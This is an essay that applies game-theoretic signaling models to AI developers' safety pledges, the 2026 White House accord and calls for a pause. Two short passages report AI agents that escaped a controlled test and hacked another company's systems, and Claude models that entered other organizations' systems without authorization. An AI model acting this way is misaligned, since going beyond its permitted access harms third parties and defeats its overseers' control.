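# Costly signaling and cheap talk in AI developers' safety commitments

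## What a safety promise can tell an outsider

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish safety policies, sign pledges, warn about the technology they sell and sometimes delay a model's release. Governments, customers and the public must decide how much weight these acts deserve, but they can't see how much profit, or how much of its lead over rivals, a company would give up for safety. A developer that would give up a great deal and one that would give up nothing can both publish the sentence "we will not release a model that we believe to be dangerous."

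Signaling theory is the part of game theory that deals with this problem. It starts from the premise that an act reveals a motive only to the extent that someone with a different motive would have acted differently.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Critics quickly attacked their motives, as Olson (2026) described in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had long dismissed such proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to keep competitors out. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker took the milder view that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but that the rules would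 also be good for his business. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and observers expected it to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion.

If Sacks is right about the incentive, a leading developer with no interest in safety would also have endorsed the pause, so the endorsement is little evidence of anyone's motives. The four companies may still have been sincere. Baker could believe in Amodei's sincerity for other reasons, such as his record, and still hold that this proposal didn't prove it.

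The wider public has doubts too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*). In a survey that Anthropic itself published, only 15% of Americans were willing to leave decisions about the development and use of AI to the companies that build it. With trust that low, even a sincere developer needs some way to show outsiders that it differs from the rest.

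### Senders, receivers and types

*Lecture 3* of Alexander Wolitzky's game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the standard set-up for a communication game, in which a *sender* with private information takes an action, and a *receiver* observes it and then does something that affects them both. Here the sender is an AI developer, and the receiver might be a regulator deciding whether to write a rule or an engineer deciding whether to take a job.

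The private information is the sender's *type*, which for a developer means how much profit or competitive lead it would give up for safety. The simplest version has two types. A *sincere developer* would give up a substantial amount. An *insincere developer* would not, but it gains when others think it would. A developer can be insincere in this sense without malice.

The *message* is whatever the receiver observes, such as a sentence, a signature or a postponed launch. The receiver's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each type, before and after seeing the message.

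Three patterns can result. Under *pooling*, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type. Under *separation*, each type acts differently, so the receiver can identify the type from the act. Most real cases probably fall under *partial separation*, where both types sometimes send the message but one sends it more often.

### How much a signature should move a belief

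Suppose an outsider's starting belief, or *prior*, is that a given developer is sincere with probability 0.4. If every developer then signs a pledge, the belief should stay at 0.4, because the developer would have signed whether or not it was sincere. Du (2023) states the general rule in the lecture notes *Signaling Games*. Under pooling, where every type of sender sends the same message, the belief after the message equals the prior.

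Suppose instead that 90% of sincere developers sign and 30% of insincere ones do. Picture 100 developers, 40 sincere and 60 insincere. The signers are 36 of the sincere and 18 of the insincere, 54 in all, and so the chance that a signer is sincere is 36 out of 54. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(sincere | signs) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

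When a developer signs, the outsider's belief that it is sincere rises from 0.4 to 0.67, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that it is insincere. The outsider would have learned more from a refusal. Only 4 of the 46 developers that do not sign are sincere, so the belief would have dropped to about 0.09.

The result depends on the ratio between the two signing rates, here three to one. If 30% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones signed, a signature would again raise the belief to 0.67. If insincere developers found signing more attractive, so that 80% of them signed along with 90% of sincere ones, the belief would reach 0.43, barely above where it began.

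A second pledge does not necessarily give an outsider more evidence that a developer is sincere. If it had the same signing rates as the first and each insincere developer decided afresh whether to sign, two signatures would raise the outsider's belief that the developer is sincere to about 0.86. But if every developer that signed the first pledge, sincere or not, also signs the second, the second signature adds no information and the belief stays at 0.67.

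All of this assumes that the outsider knows the signing rates, and nobody does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes a market in which an employer hires many people, later learns how productive they are, and corrects its beliefs from experience. Outsiders judging AI developers can observe only a handful of companies, and a company's willingness to sacrifice profit may never be fully tested. They have to estimate the rates by reasoning about what each type of company would lose and gain by signing.

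### Cheap talk, costly signals, commitments and disclosure

People often use "commitment" or "signal" for almost anything a developer does about safety. These words cover four different things, each of which gives an outsider a different reason to believe the developer.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined *cheap talk* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong one. The employer can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would hurt her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim. A developer describing its own devotion to safety is usually in that position, because developers want the regulator to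 think well of them whether or not they are devoted to safety. Farrell and Rabin note that sensible listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

A *costly signal* is an act whose cost makes it worthwhile for one type of sender but not for another. In Spence's model, education distinguishes able applicants from less able ones only because it costs the able ones less. Similarly, if every large developer would fund an expensive safety team whatever its motives, an outsider who sees such a team learns only that the developer is large.

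*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which is about states rather than companies, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something later, and calls it credible if the other side believes the sender will keep it. The paper describes two ways to make a commitment credible. The sender can convey information about what it wants, or it can change its own later incentives or options so that breaking the promise is no longer in its interest or no longer possible. The second way works even if the receiver never learns what the sender wants. If a developer gave an outside body a legal veto over its launches, a regulator could rely on the veto even if it thought the developer was insincere.

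One act can both signal intent and change the incentive to follow through. Patell and Guest give the example of a country that mobilizes troops in a crisis. The expense shows the country's resolve, and the troops put it in a better position to fight. A public promise can likewise convey information today and expose the company to embarrassment if it later backs down.

*Verifiable disclosure* is information that the receiver, or someone it trusts, can check. The sender can withhold it but cannot successfully lie about it. For example, a test result that an independent laboratory can reproduce establishes a fact about the model but not the developer's motives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a scale. Most real statements fall in between, where a sender can misreport but faces some penalty or risk, such as being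 caught by a random audit.

The meaning of "costly signal" varies between fields. CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. Under that definition, the cost comes from breaking the promise, whereas in Spence's model everyone who sends the signal bears the cost, including those telling the truth. Readers who see the phrase in a policy paper should check which cost the writer means.

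The theory is about half a century old, with some earlier roots. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, credits Thomas Schelling with noticing by 1960 that talk works differently when parties share interests than when their interests are opposed. Spence published his model of education in 1973 and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2001 with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, according to the HET Website's *A. Michael Spence, 1943-*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of verifiable disclosure in 1981. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled what a better-informed sender can convey to a receiver by talk alone. In the 1990s James Fearon and other scholars of international relations applied costly signals to disputes between states, and writers on AI policy have borrowed mostly from their work.

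### What developers say, and to whom

Developers make five main kinds of statements about safety, which differ a good deal in how far an outsider can later hold the company to them.

| Statement | What it contains | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The company's purpose, in general terms | Usually nothing definite |
| Safety framework | A policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards | Releasing a model past a threshold without the safeguard, unless the company has first rewritten the policy |
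| Joint pledge | Undertakings that several developers sign together, sometimes at a government's request | Failing to do what the text lists, where the text is specific |
| Model report | The tests a developer ran on a model, and the results | False or selective results, where outsiders can check them |
| Public warning | A claim that the technology is dangerous | Nothing, unless a promise comes with it |

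A document can mix several of the four things above. A safety framework may open with cheap talk about responsibility, go on to a promise with a definite threshold, and end with test results that an outsider could check. Judging such a document clause by clause makes more sense than giving it one grade.

Joint pledges have a mixed record of persuading people. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage discussed the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. He saw them as an attempt to achieve and communicate harmlessness, but one that was not yet credible. As evidence, he cited public distrust and policymakers' wish to go beyond voluntary measures. Polls from 2026 give little reason to revise that judgment.

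The same safety statement reaches several audiences, and each can reward the developer in its own way. Staff decide whether to join or stay, customers whether to buy, investors whether to invest, and regulators whether to intervene. Brundage points out that rivals also want to know whether others are taking precautions, because if so, they don't need to cut corners to keep up. A warning aimed at regulators can also appeal to investors, who may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Olson reports that Anthropic's combination of dire warnings and fundraising keeps causing confusion. Audiences also differ in what they can see. An employee, for example, may know whether the company ran the tests it describes to the press.

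Formal statements are only part of the evidence. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) questions the usual focus on stated commitments and draws attention to the signals organizations give off in their ordinary business. A developer's hiring and its spending on testing can be informative even if nobody meant them as messages. The paper also points out that outsiders may lack the power to demand the signals they want.

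### Sincere does not mean safe

Sincerity is a matter of degree, so dividing developers into sincere and insincere is a simplification. Kartik's model, which lets the sender's type take any value between 0 and 1, describes companies more accurately. One developer might accept a delay of at most a week for the sake of safety, another at most three months, and a third might abandon a model altogether. A one-month delay with no offsetting gain distinguishes the first developer from the other two, but not the second from the third. A sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only up to its own size, and a company that has given up a small sum has not shown what it would do with its whole business at stake.

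A sender's type can also change. Patell and Guest stress that a government's leaders change and the aims of those who remain drift, so a signal that was accurate when sent may mislead later. The same is surely true of a company that changes its board or chief executive.

Even a sincere safety promise may come from a developer that lacks the competence to keep it. Brundage lists what outsiders would need to be confident of before they regard a developer as harmless. The developer's statements about risks and about how people use its technology must be complete and accurate, and it must not plan to cause harm. It must also not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that thieves can steal it and cause one. Good motives help with honesty and intent but less with accidents and security, because a sincere developer may still be careless,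 unskilled or wrong about what its models can do.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a sincere developer avoids a serious accident with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. An outsider who thinks the developer is sincere with probability 0.4 would then put its chance of avoiding an accident at 0.68. The pledge in the earlier example raises the outsider's belief in sincerity to 0.67, but raises the estimate of safety only to about 0.73. Even proof of sincerity would raise that estimate only to 0.8.

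In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. Even an outsider who was entirely right about OpenAI's motives could have failed to predict the incident.

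## Checking whether the statement costs anything to make

To judge whether a developer is sincere, an outsider can start by asking whether an insincere developer would lose anything by making the same statement. If not, insincere developers will make it as readily as sincere ones, which game theorists call pooling.

"We take safety seriously" fails the test because an insincere developer can publish it as easily as a sincere one. If only sincere developers said it, outsiders would trust any developer that did, and the insincere developers would all start saying it to win that trust. Outsiders could then no longer use it to identify the sincere ones. The sentence may well be true of some of the companies that publish it, but a sincere developer can't solve the problem by rewording it, because an insincere one can copy any wording.

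A developer that publishes the statement "our tests found that this model can help an amateur make a weapon" may lose customers and attract regulators, so an insincere developer has a reason to withhold it.

The test covers only the cost of making a statement. A promise that is free to make can still be expensive to break.

### How much a biased developer can convey

Developers' interests partly overlap with those of outsiders. A developer may want the public to trust its model somewhat more than the model deserves, but not so much that hospitals use it for work it will do badly. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information talk can convey when interests partly overlap. In the version below, the developer privately knows how safe its model is, and its willingness to give up profit plays no part.

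Let the model's true safety be θ, a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). The developer knows θ, but outsiders know only that it is equally likely to be any value in this range. The developer sends a message, which has no direct effect on its payoff, and outsiders then choose a level of trust, *a*, which stands for how widely they use the model and how lightly they regulate it. Outsiders want *a* to equal θ, while the developer wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the developer's *bias*. Each side loses the square of the distance between *a* and the number it wants.

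Suppose a developer's bias, b, is 0.05. If its model's true safety is 0.50, it wants outsiders to act as if it were 0.55. If outsiders believed exact numbers, the developer would report 0.55. Outsiders who knew the bias would mark the report down, so the developer would have to exaggerate more, and they would mark it down further. *Comparative Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, describes this spiral, in which exact reports lose all credibility.

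Vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the developer can say only "dangerous", "middling" or "safe", and outsiders base their trust on the average safety of the models each word covers. The developer can then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may earn it more trust than it wants.

The boundaries between categories fall where a developer is indifferent between two neighboring messages. Call the boundaries c₀ = 0, c₁, c₂ and so on up to 1. When outsiders hear that θ lies between two boundaries, they choose the midpoint. A developer exactly at cᵢ wants trust of cᵢ + b, and it is indifferent when that number lies halfway between the midpoints on either side:

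cᵢ + b = ½ × [(cᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ)/2 + (cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

(cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ) = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. If the lowest of three intervals has width x, the widths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so 3x + 0.6 = 1 and x = 0.133. A fourth interval would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Message | True safety it covers | Width of the interval | Trust that outsiders give |
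|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "Safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A developer with θ = 0.10 shows why nobody lies. It wants trust of 0.15. If it admits that its model is dangerous, it gets 0.067, which is 0.083 too little, and if it says "middling", it gets 0.300, which is 0.15 too much. It tells the truth because that gets it closer to the trust it wants.

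"Safe" is the vaguest of the three messages because it covers more than half of all models, including some in the lower half of the safety scale. "Dangerous" covers a range a quarter as wide. An outsider can therefore infer a model's safety more precisely from an admission of danger than from an assurance of safety, even when nobody can check either.

As the bias grows, the developer can convey less. At b = 0.1 only two messages remain, with the boundary at 0.3. At b = 0.2 the boundary is at 0.1, so a developer admits danger only if its model is in the most dangerous tenth, and every other developer says "safe". With two messages, the lower interval has width (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero at b = 0.25. From that point on, outsiders ignore the developer's statement and act on the average, 0.5. Talk reduces the outsiders' average squared error by 81% at b = 0.05, 63% at 0.1, 27% at 0.2 and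 none at 0.25.

These figures are the best case. Even with a small bias, another outcome is also stable: outsiders ignore all messages, so developers take no care over them. The model also assumes that outsiders know the bias, b, and that a developer dislikes being trusted too much. A developer that wants as much trust as it can get, however dangerous its AI system, has no reason to claim only "middling" safety, so outsiders learn nothing from what it says about overall safety.

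### When free talk is still informative

A small bias means that the two sides want nearly the same thing. If a developer tells a government security agency that thieves are trying to steal its model, the agency can reasonably believe it without proof, because both want to prevent the theft. The developer has a large bias when it tells the same agency that its models need no regulation. So outsiders should judge the bias separately for each topic, and for each audience too, since a company may speak differently when investors are listening.

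A developer with a large bias can still make a credible statement by comparing topics. Suppose it has safeguards against cyberattacks and against biological misuse, and the quality of each is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If it says its cyber safeguards are stronger, outsiders estimate their quality at 2/3 and that of the biological safeguards at 1/3, which are the averages for the higher and lower of two such numbers.

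The developer would not gain by reversing the ranking. Suppose the true values are 0.8 for cyber and 0.4 for biology, and the bias is 0.5, twice the level at which talk about a single topic becomes useless. The developer then wants trust of 1.3 and 0.9. Its squared losses add up to 0.72 with the true ranking and 0.99 with the false one. The size of the bias does not affect this comparison, because any ranking that raises trust on one topic lowers it on the other by the same amount. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) give general conditions under which such rankings are credible. The two sides must agree on which topic deserves the higher action, but they can disagree strongly about how high it should be. For example, a stock analyst who would like clients to buy everything can still sort stocks credibly into "buy" and "sell".

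*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) extends the result to a sender that wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Such a sender can always make some credible comparison, but it may not be a plain ranking. For example, if regulators react more strongly to biological risk than to cyber risk, a developer gains by calling its biological safeguards the stronger ones, and outsiders have to allow for that incentive.

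An interviewer could apply this by asking a developer which of its safeguards it would least like to rely on. The answer would probably be more informative than a general assurance, but it would not show whether any of the safeguards is good enough. A developer whose safeguards score 0.2 and 0.1 would rank them the same way as one whose safeguards score 0.9 and 0.8.

### The White House accord of September 2026

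On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

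The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the monitoring. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

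The accord's wording is partly advice and partly promise. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that companies "should" implement the four layers. But CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* reported that the accord also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers defines a dangerous capability or requires a company to hold back a model that fails its audit.

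The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He also promised a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

A company that did not intend to keep the accord's commitments would have lost almost nothing by signing, and might have gained a good deal. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, at a time when more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. A company interested only in profit would want to avoid those rules, and would not want to be the only frontier developer that had not signed.

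Some of the signatories had also promised much of this before. Eastland reports that several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), published two weeks before the signing, described OpenAI's support for a bill that would make outside evaluators compulsory and Amodei's proposal to give evaluators "employee-like access". Musk had called for companies to test one another's models. The accord added little to the obligations of a developer that had already made such promises. A company that had promised less took on more by signing, but it could sign without intending to follow through.

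The promise about hacking is weak evidence for another reason. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Any developer wants to prevent these incidents, whatever it thinks about safety in general, because they expose it to lawsuits and frighten customers.

So the signatures should barely change an outsider's belief about which of the six companies is sincere. Miles Brundage's doubts about the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 apply here too. Zuckerberg was more hopeful, writing that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Working controls could justify that confidence, but they would first have to exist,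 and somebody would have to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults that testers find. Under the accord, each company's own board has that duty.

On December 3, 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim" to meet by January 31 as well. Hiring an auditor costs money, so from December a company could not comply with the accord for free. But the fee is trivial for companies of this size, and an insincere company would surely pay it to avoid a public failure.

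### Pledges to slow down if rivals do

A developer can also promise to slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. Suppose slowing down alone for six months would cost an insincere developer $10 billion, mostly because rivals would overtake it, while slowing down alongside all of them would cost it only $2 billion. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they will all agree, the pledge has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million, even if it would keep its word. It will make the pledge for any goodwill worth more than that. A company in the lead might even profit from a joint slowdown, a suspicion David Sacks and Bill Gurley raised about the proposals of September 2026.

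A sincere developer also has good reasons to make its pledge depend on what rivals do. If it slowed down alone, a less careful company might take the lead, and the world could be no safer. So readers can't tell from this condition alone whether a developer is sincere.

A pledge to slow down if rivals do costs more when the condition is easier to meet and harder to dispute. A developer that promises to slow down if two named competitors do takes a larger risk than one that waits for every company in the world. The pledge costs less if the developer itself decides whether its rivals have slowed down, because it can always point to one that hasn't.

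In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It contains no promise to slow down, even jointly.

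OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced both statements. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition and cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic had already said that the world should have the option of a temporary slowdown, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Neither company said what it would do or when.

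These endorsements fail the test more clearly than a conditional pledge would. A developer that intended to keep racing could have published either statement. It loses nothing if governments never build the tools, and it can argue about the details if they start to. The condition is also demanding. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, commented that the plan "works only if it is done internationally", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. He may be right, but the more countries have to take part, the less likely it is that anyone will ever ask a company to act on its endorsement.

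The employees' signatures are hard to interpret too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. Mowshowitz admired the drafting because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether to act now, but this breadth also makes each signature less informative. He cites one count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had.

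Defenders can reply that such statements have uses other than revealing sincerity, such as helping companies coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. Two companies that are both willing to slow down might still race because each expects the other to.

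Suppose a developer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the developer believes its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. It should slow down when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5 it races, but if public statements raise p to 0.8, it slows down, even though the statements cost nothing to make and bind nobody.

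This has two problems. First, a developer that has decided to race still prefers a rival that slows down, because it then gets 3 instead of 2, so it would also claim to be willing to slow down. Second, if racing against a slower rival were worth 5, the developer would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no statement could change that. The developers would need a way to check and enforce a joint slowdown. The letter is a request for such tools, and a company that helped build them would be making its own promises harder to escape. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved. An outsider could learn more from whether OpenAI and Anthropic assign engineers to that work than from their endorsements.

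Cheap talk also gives critics a standard to cite. If one of the accord's six signatories has no external auditor on January 1, 2027, a journalist can quote the deadline it agreed to. Vague wording makes the standard harder to apply. If a board committee only aims to meet, it may have kept to that wording even if it never meets. OpenAI's statement refers to an unspecified point in the future, so the company can say for years that this point has not yet come.

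## Working out what cost would separate sincere from insincere developers

A costly act may still fail to show that a developer is sincere, because an insincere developer will do the same if convincing outsiders is worth more to it than the act costs. Spence showed how to work out which costs would deter this, using the example of job applicants who study to earn more.

### Spence's job market

An employer cannot tell able applicants, whose work is worth 2, from less able ones, whose work is worth 1. Applicants can study before they apply, and each unit of education costs a less able applicant 1 and an able one 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Studying doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so it is useful only as a signal.

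Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will then get exactly y* or none at all, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. A less able applicant nets 2 − y* if she studies and 1 if she does not, so she won't study if y* is above 1. An able applicant nets 2 − y*/2 if she studies, so she will study if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer later finds that its educated workers are worth 2 and the others 1, so it has no reason to change what it pays.

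Spence noted that the same characteristic can be a signal for one kind of job but not for another, because its cost may fall as one ability rises but not as others do.

### The same model with weeks of delay

When a developer postpones a model, the signal is the number of weeks of delay, and the reward is what the developer gains when outsiders believe it is sincere. The delay separates sincere developers from insincere ones only if sincere developers at least break even by delaying and insincere developers lose by imitating them.

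Suppose, with invented numbers, that convincing outsiders is worth $600 million to either type and that each week of delay costs $150 million in lost business. A sincere developer values the added safety at $100 million a week, so each week leaves it only $50 million worse off. An insincere developer puts no value on the added safety and bears the full $150 million. For a delay of t weeks, with amounts in millions of dollars, the conditions are:

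Insincere developer loses by imitating: 150t > 600, so t > 4

Sincere developer at least breaks even: 50t ≤ 600, so t ≤ 12

| Weeks of delay | Insincere developer's gain or loss | Sincere developer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$300 million | +$500 million |
| 4 | 0 | +$400 million |
| 5 | −$150 million | +$350 million |
| 8 | −$600 million | +$200 million |
| 12 | −$1.2 billion | 0 |
| 14 | −$1.5 billion | −$100 million |

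A delay of more than 4 weeks and up to 12 separates sincere from insincere developers. An insincere developer would still gain by copying a shorter delay, and would break even at exactly 4 weeks. Neither type would choose to wait more than 12 weeks, so if a developer waited 20, outsiders should suspect that their own figures were wrong or that the developer had some other reason to wait, such as a model that wasn't ready.

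The minimum delay rises with the reward for convincing outsiders. If convincing them were worth $1.2 billion, the delay would have to be longer than 8 weeks. So the more generously customers and governments treat developers that seem sincere, the more a sincere one has to give up to stand out. Good publicity for any developer that delays would raise the minimum too.

The longest delay a sincere developer would accept depends on how much it values another week of testing. This value probably falls with time, because testers find the most obvious problems first. Suppose the developer values the added safety at $100 million a week for six weeks and $20 million a week after that. The first six weeks then have a net cost of $300 million, and each later week has a net cost of $130 million, so the developer would wait at most 8.3 weeks.

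Developers must also be able to choose a delay of a suitable length. Spence imagined that job applicants could get only one unit of education or three. One unit would not deter less able applicants, and three would cost more able applicants too much, so nobody would study. A developer that could launch only once every 13 weeks would have the same problem. Waiting for the next launch date would cost a sincere developer $650 million, more than the reward, so both sincere and insincere developers would launch on time.

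### The single-crossing condition

The example works because each further week of delay costs the sincere developer less than it costs the insincere one. Economists call this the *single-crossing condition*. The name comes from a graph of reward against weeks of delay, where each developer has a line joining the combinations it finds equally good. The insincere developer needs another $150 million to accept each further week and the sincere developer needs another $50 million, so their lines are straight with different slopes and cross only once.

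So any reward large enough to persuade an insincere developer to wait an extra week will also persuade a sincere one. The sincere developer will therefore wait at least as long as the insincere one, whatever rewards outsiders attach to different lengths of delay.

Now suppose that a week costs both types $150 million, because the sincere developer sees no safety benefit in waiting. A delay would have to be longer than 4 weeks to deter the insincere developer and no longer than 4 weeks to be worthwhile for the sincere one. No delay meets both conditions, and changing the reward doesn't help, because it moves both limits equally. Many expensive acts have the same defect. An advertising campaign about safety, for example, costs both types the same, so it is worthwhile for both or for neither.

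Equal costs can still separate sincere from insincere developers if the rewards differ. A sincere developer might expect to keep outsiders' trust for years and value it at $900 million, while an insincere one expects to be found out sooner and values that trust at $600 million. If each week of delay costs either developer $150 million, a delay of more than 4 and up to 6 weeks costs more than the trust is worth to the insincere developer, but not to the sincere one. Biologists use similar reasoning about nestlings. Loud begging may attract predators to both hungry and well-fed chicks, but a hungry chick gains more from the food.

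The condition can also fail, because an insincere developer with a long technical lead may lose very little by waiting and could then wait longer than a sincere developer with close competitors.

### Why a larger expense is not always better evidence

Once a company has given up enough to separate sincere from insincere developers, giving up more adds no evidence of its sincerity, though people often assume it does. In the example, a five-week delay is enough to separate the types. Waiting ten weeks would cost the sincere developer another $250 million, and outsiders would learn nothing more about its type. In Spence's model, too, raising the education requirement within the separating range improves the sorting "not one bit". The extra five weeks might still make the AI model safer, which could be an excellent reason to wait.

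The shortest delay that would separate sincere from insincere developers is just over 4 weeks. Economists call separation at the lowest possible cost the *Riley outcome*, after John Riley.

A larger expense can be worse evidence of sincerity than a smaller one. Sincere and insincere developers would both pay for a $500 million advertising campaign if it won them the $600 million reward, so the campaign would not distinguish them. A five-week delay does distinguish them, even though it leaves the sincere developer only $250 million worse off before counting the reward.

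A longer delay is sometimes a stronger signal of sincerity, as is commonly assumed. If outsiders think a week's delay might cost an insincere developer as little as $100 million, they need a delay of more than 6 weeks to be sure of deterring it from imitating a sincere one. A longer delay can also distinguish developers that care a great deal about safety from those that care somewhat. In both cases, the extra length helps only because some less sincere developer would have ended its delay sooner.

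*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a more surprising exception, in which a state wants an adversary to believe it would fight. If the state decides how much to spend on displays of strength after it learns its own resolve, a resolute state has to spend enough to deter an irresolute one from copying it. But if the state can bind itself beforehand, perhaps by law or through an automated system, to a rule that links its spending to its resolve, the cheapest display the adversary can notice is enough. If the state is likely to be resolute, the best rule is to spend only when irresolute, so that spending nothing becomes the sign of resolve.

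This result does not directly apply to a developer's sincerity, because a company presumably knows its motives before it writes any rule. It might apply to the safety of a new model. Before testing the model, a developer could bind itself to postpone the launch if the results were bad. A launch on schedule could then reassure outsiders, provided the developer had no way to evade the rule.

### Why pooling can persist

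Even if a separating delay exists, developers may not use it. Suppose outsiders initially think a developer is sincere with probability 0.4, and the reward is $600 million times that probability, or $240 million. They treat a delay of 8 weeks or more as proof of sincerity and anything shorter as no evidence either way. An 8-week delay would raise the sincere developer's reward by $360 million but cost it $400 million, so it launches on time. The insincere developer does too, and outsiders' belief stays at 0.4.

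Both types can also pool on a costly act. If outsiders regard any developer that waits less than a week as insincere, and draw no conclusion from longer delays, both types will wait exactly one week. The insincere developer pays $150 million to keep a reward of $240 million, and the sincere one pays only $50 million. A one-week safety review could therefore become standard in the industry even though nobody could tell from it which companies are sincere. Spence found that education requirements can survive in the same way, although they convey no information.

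Economists use an argument called the *intuitive criterion* against the first of these outcomes. A five-week delay would cost an insincere developer $750 million, more than it could gain even if everyone believed it. A sincere developer would gain $360 million in extra reward at a cost of $250 million. So outsiders who see a five-week delay should conclude that the developer is sincere, and a sincere developer that expects them to reason this way will delay. The argument is sound, but regulators and customers would find it hard to reason this way if they have never seen such a delay before and don't know the figures.

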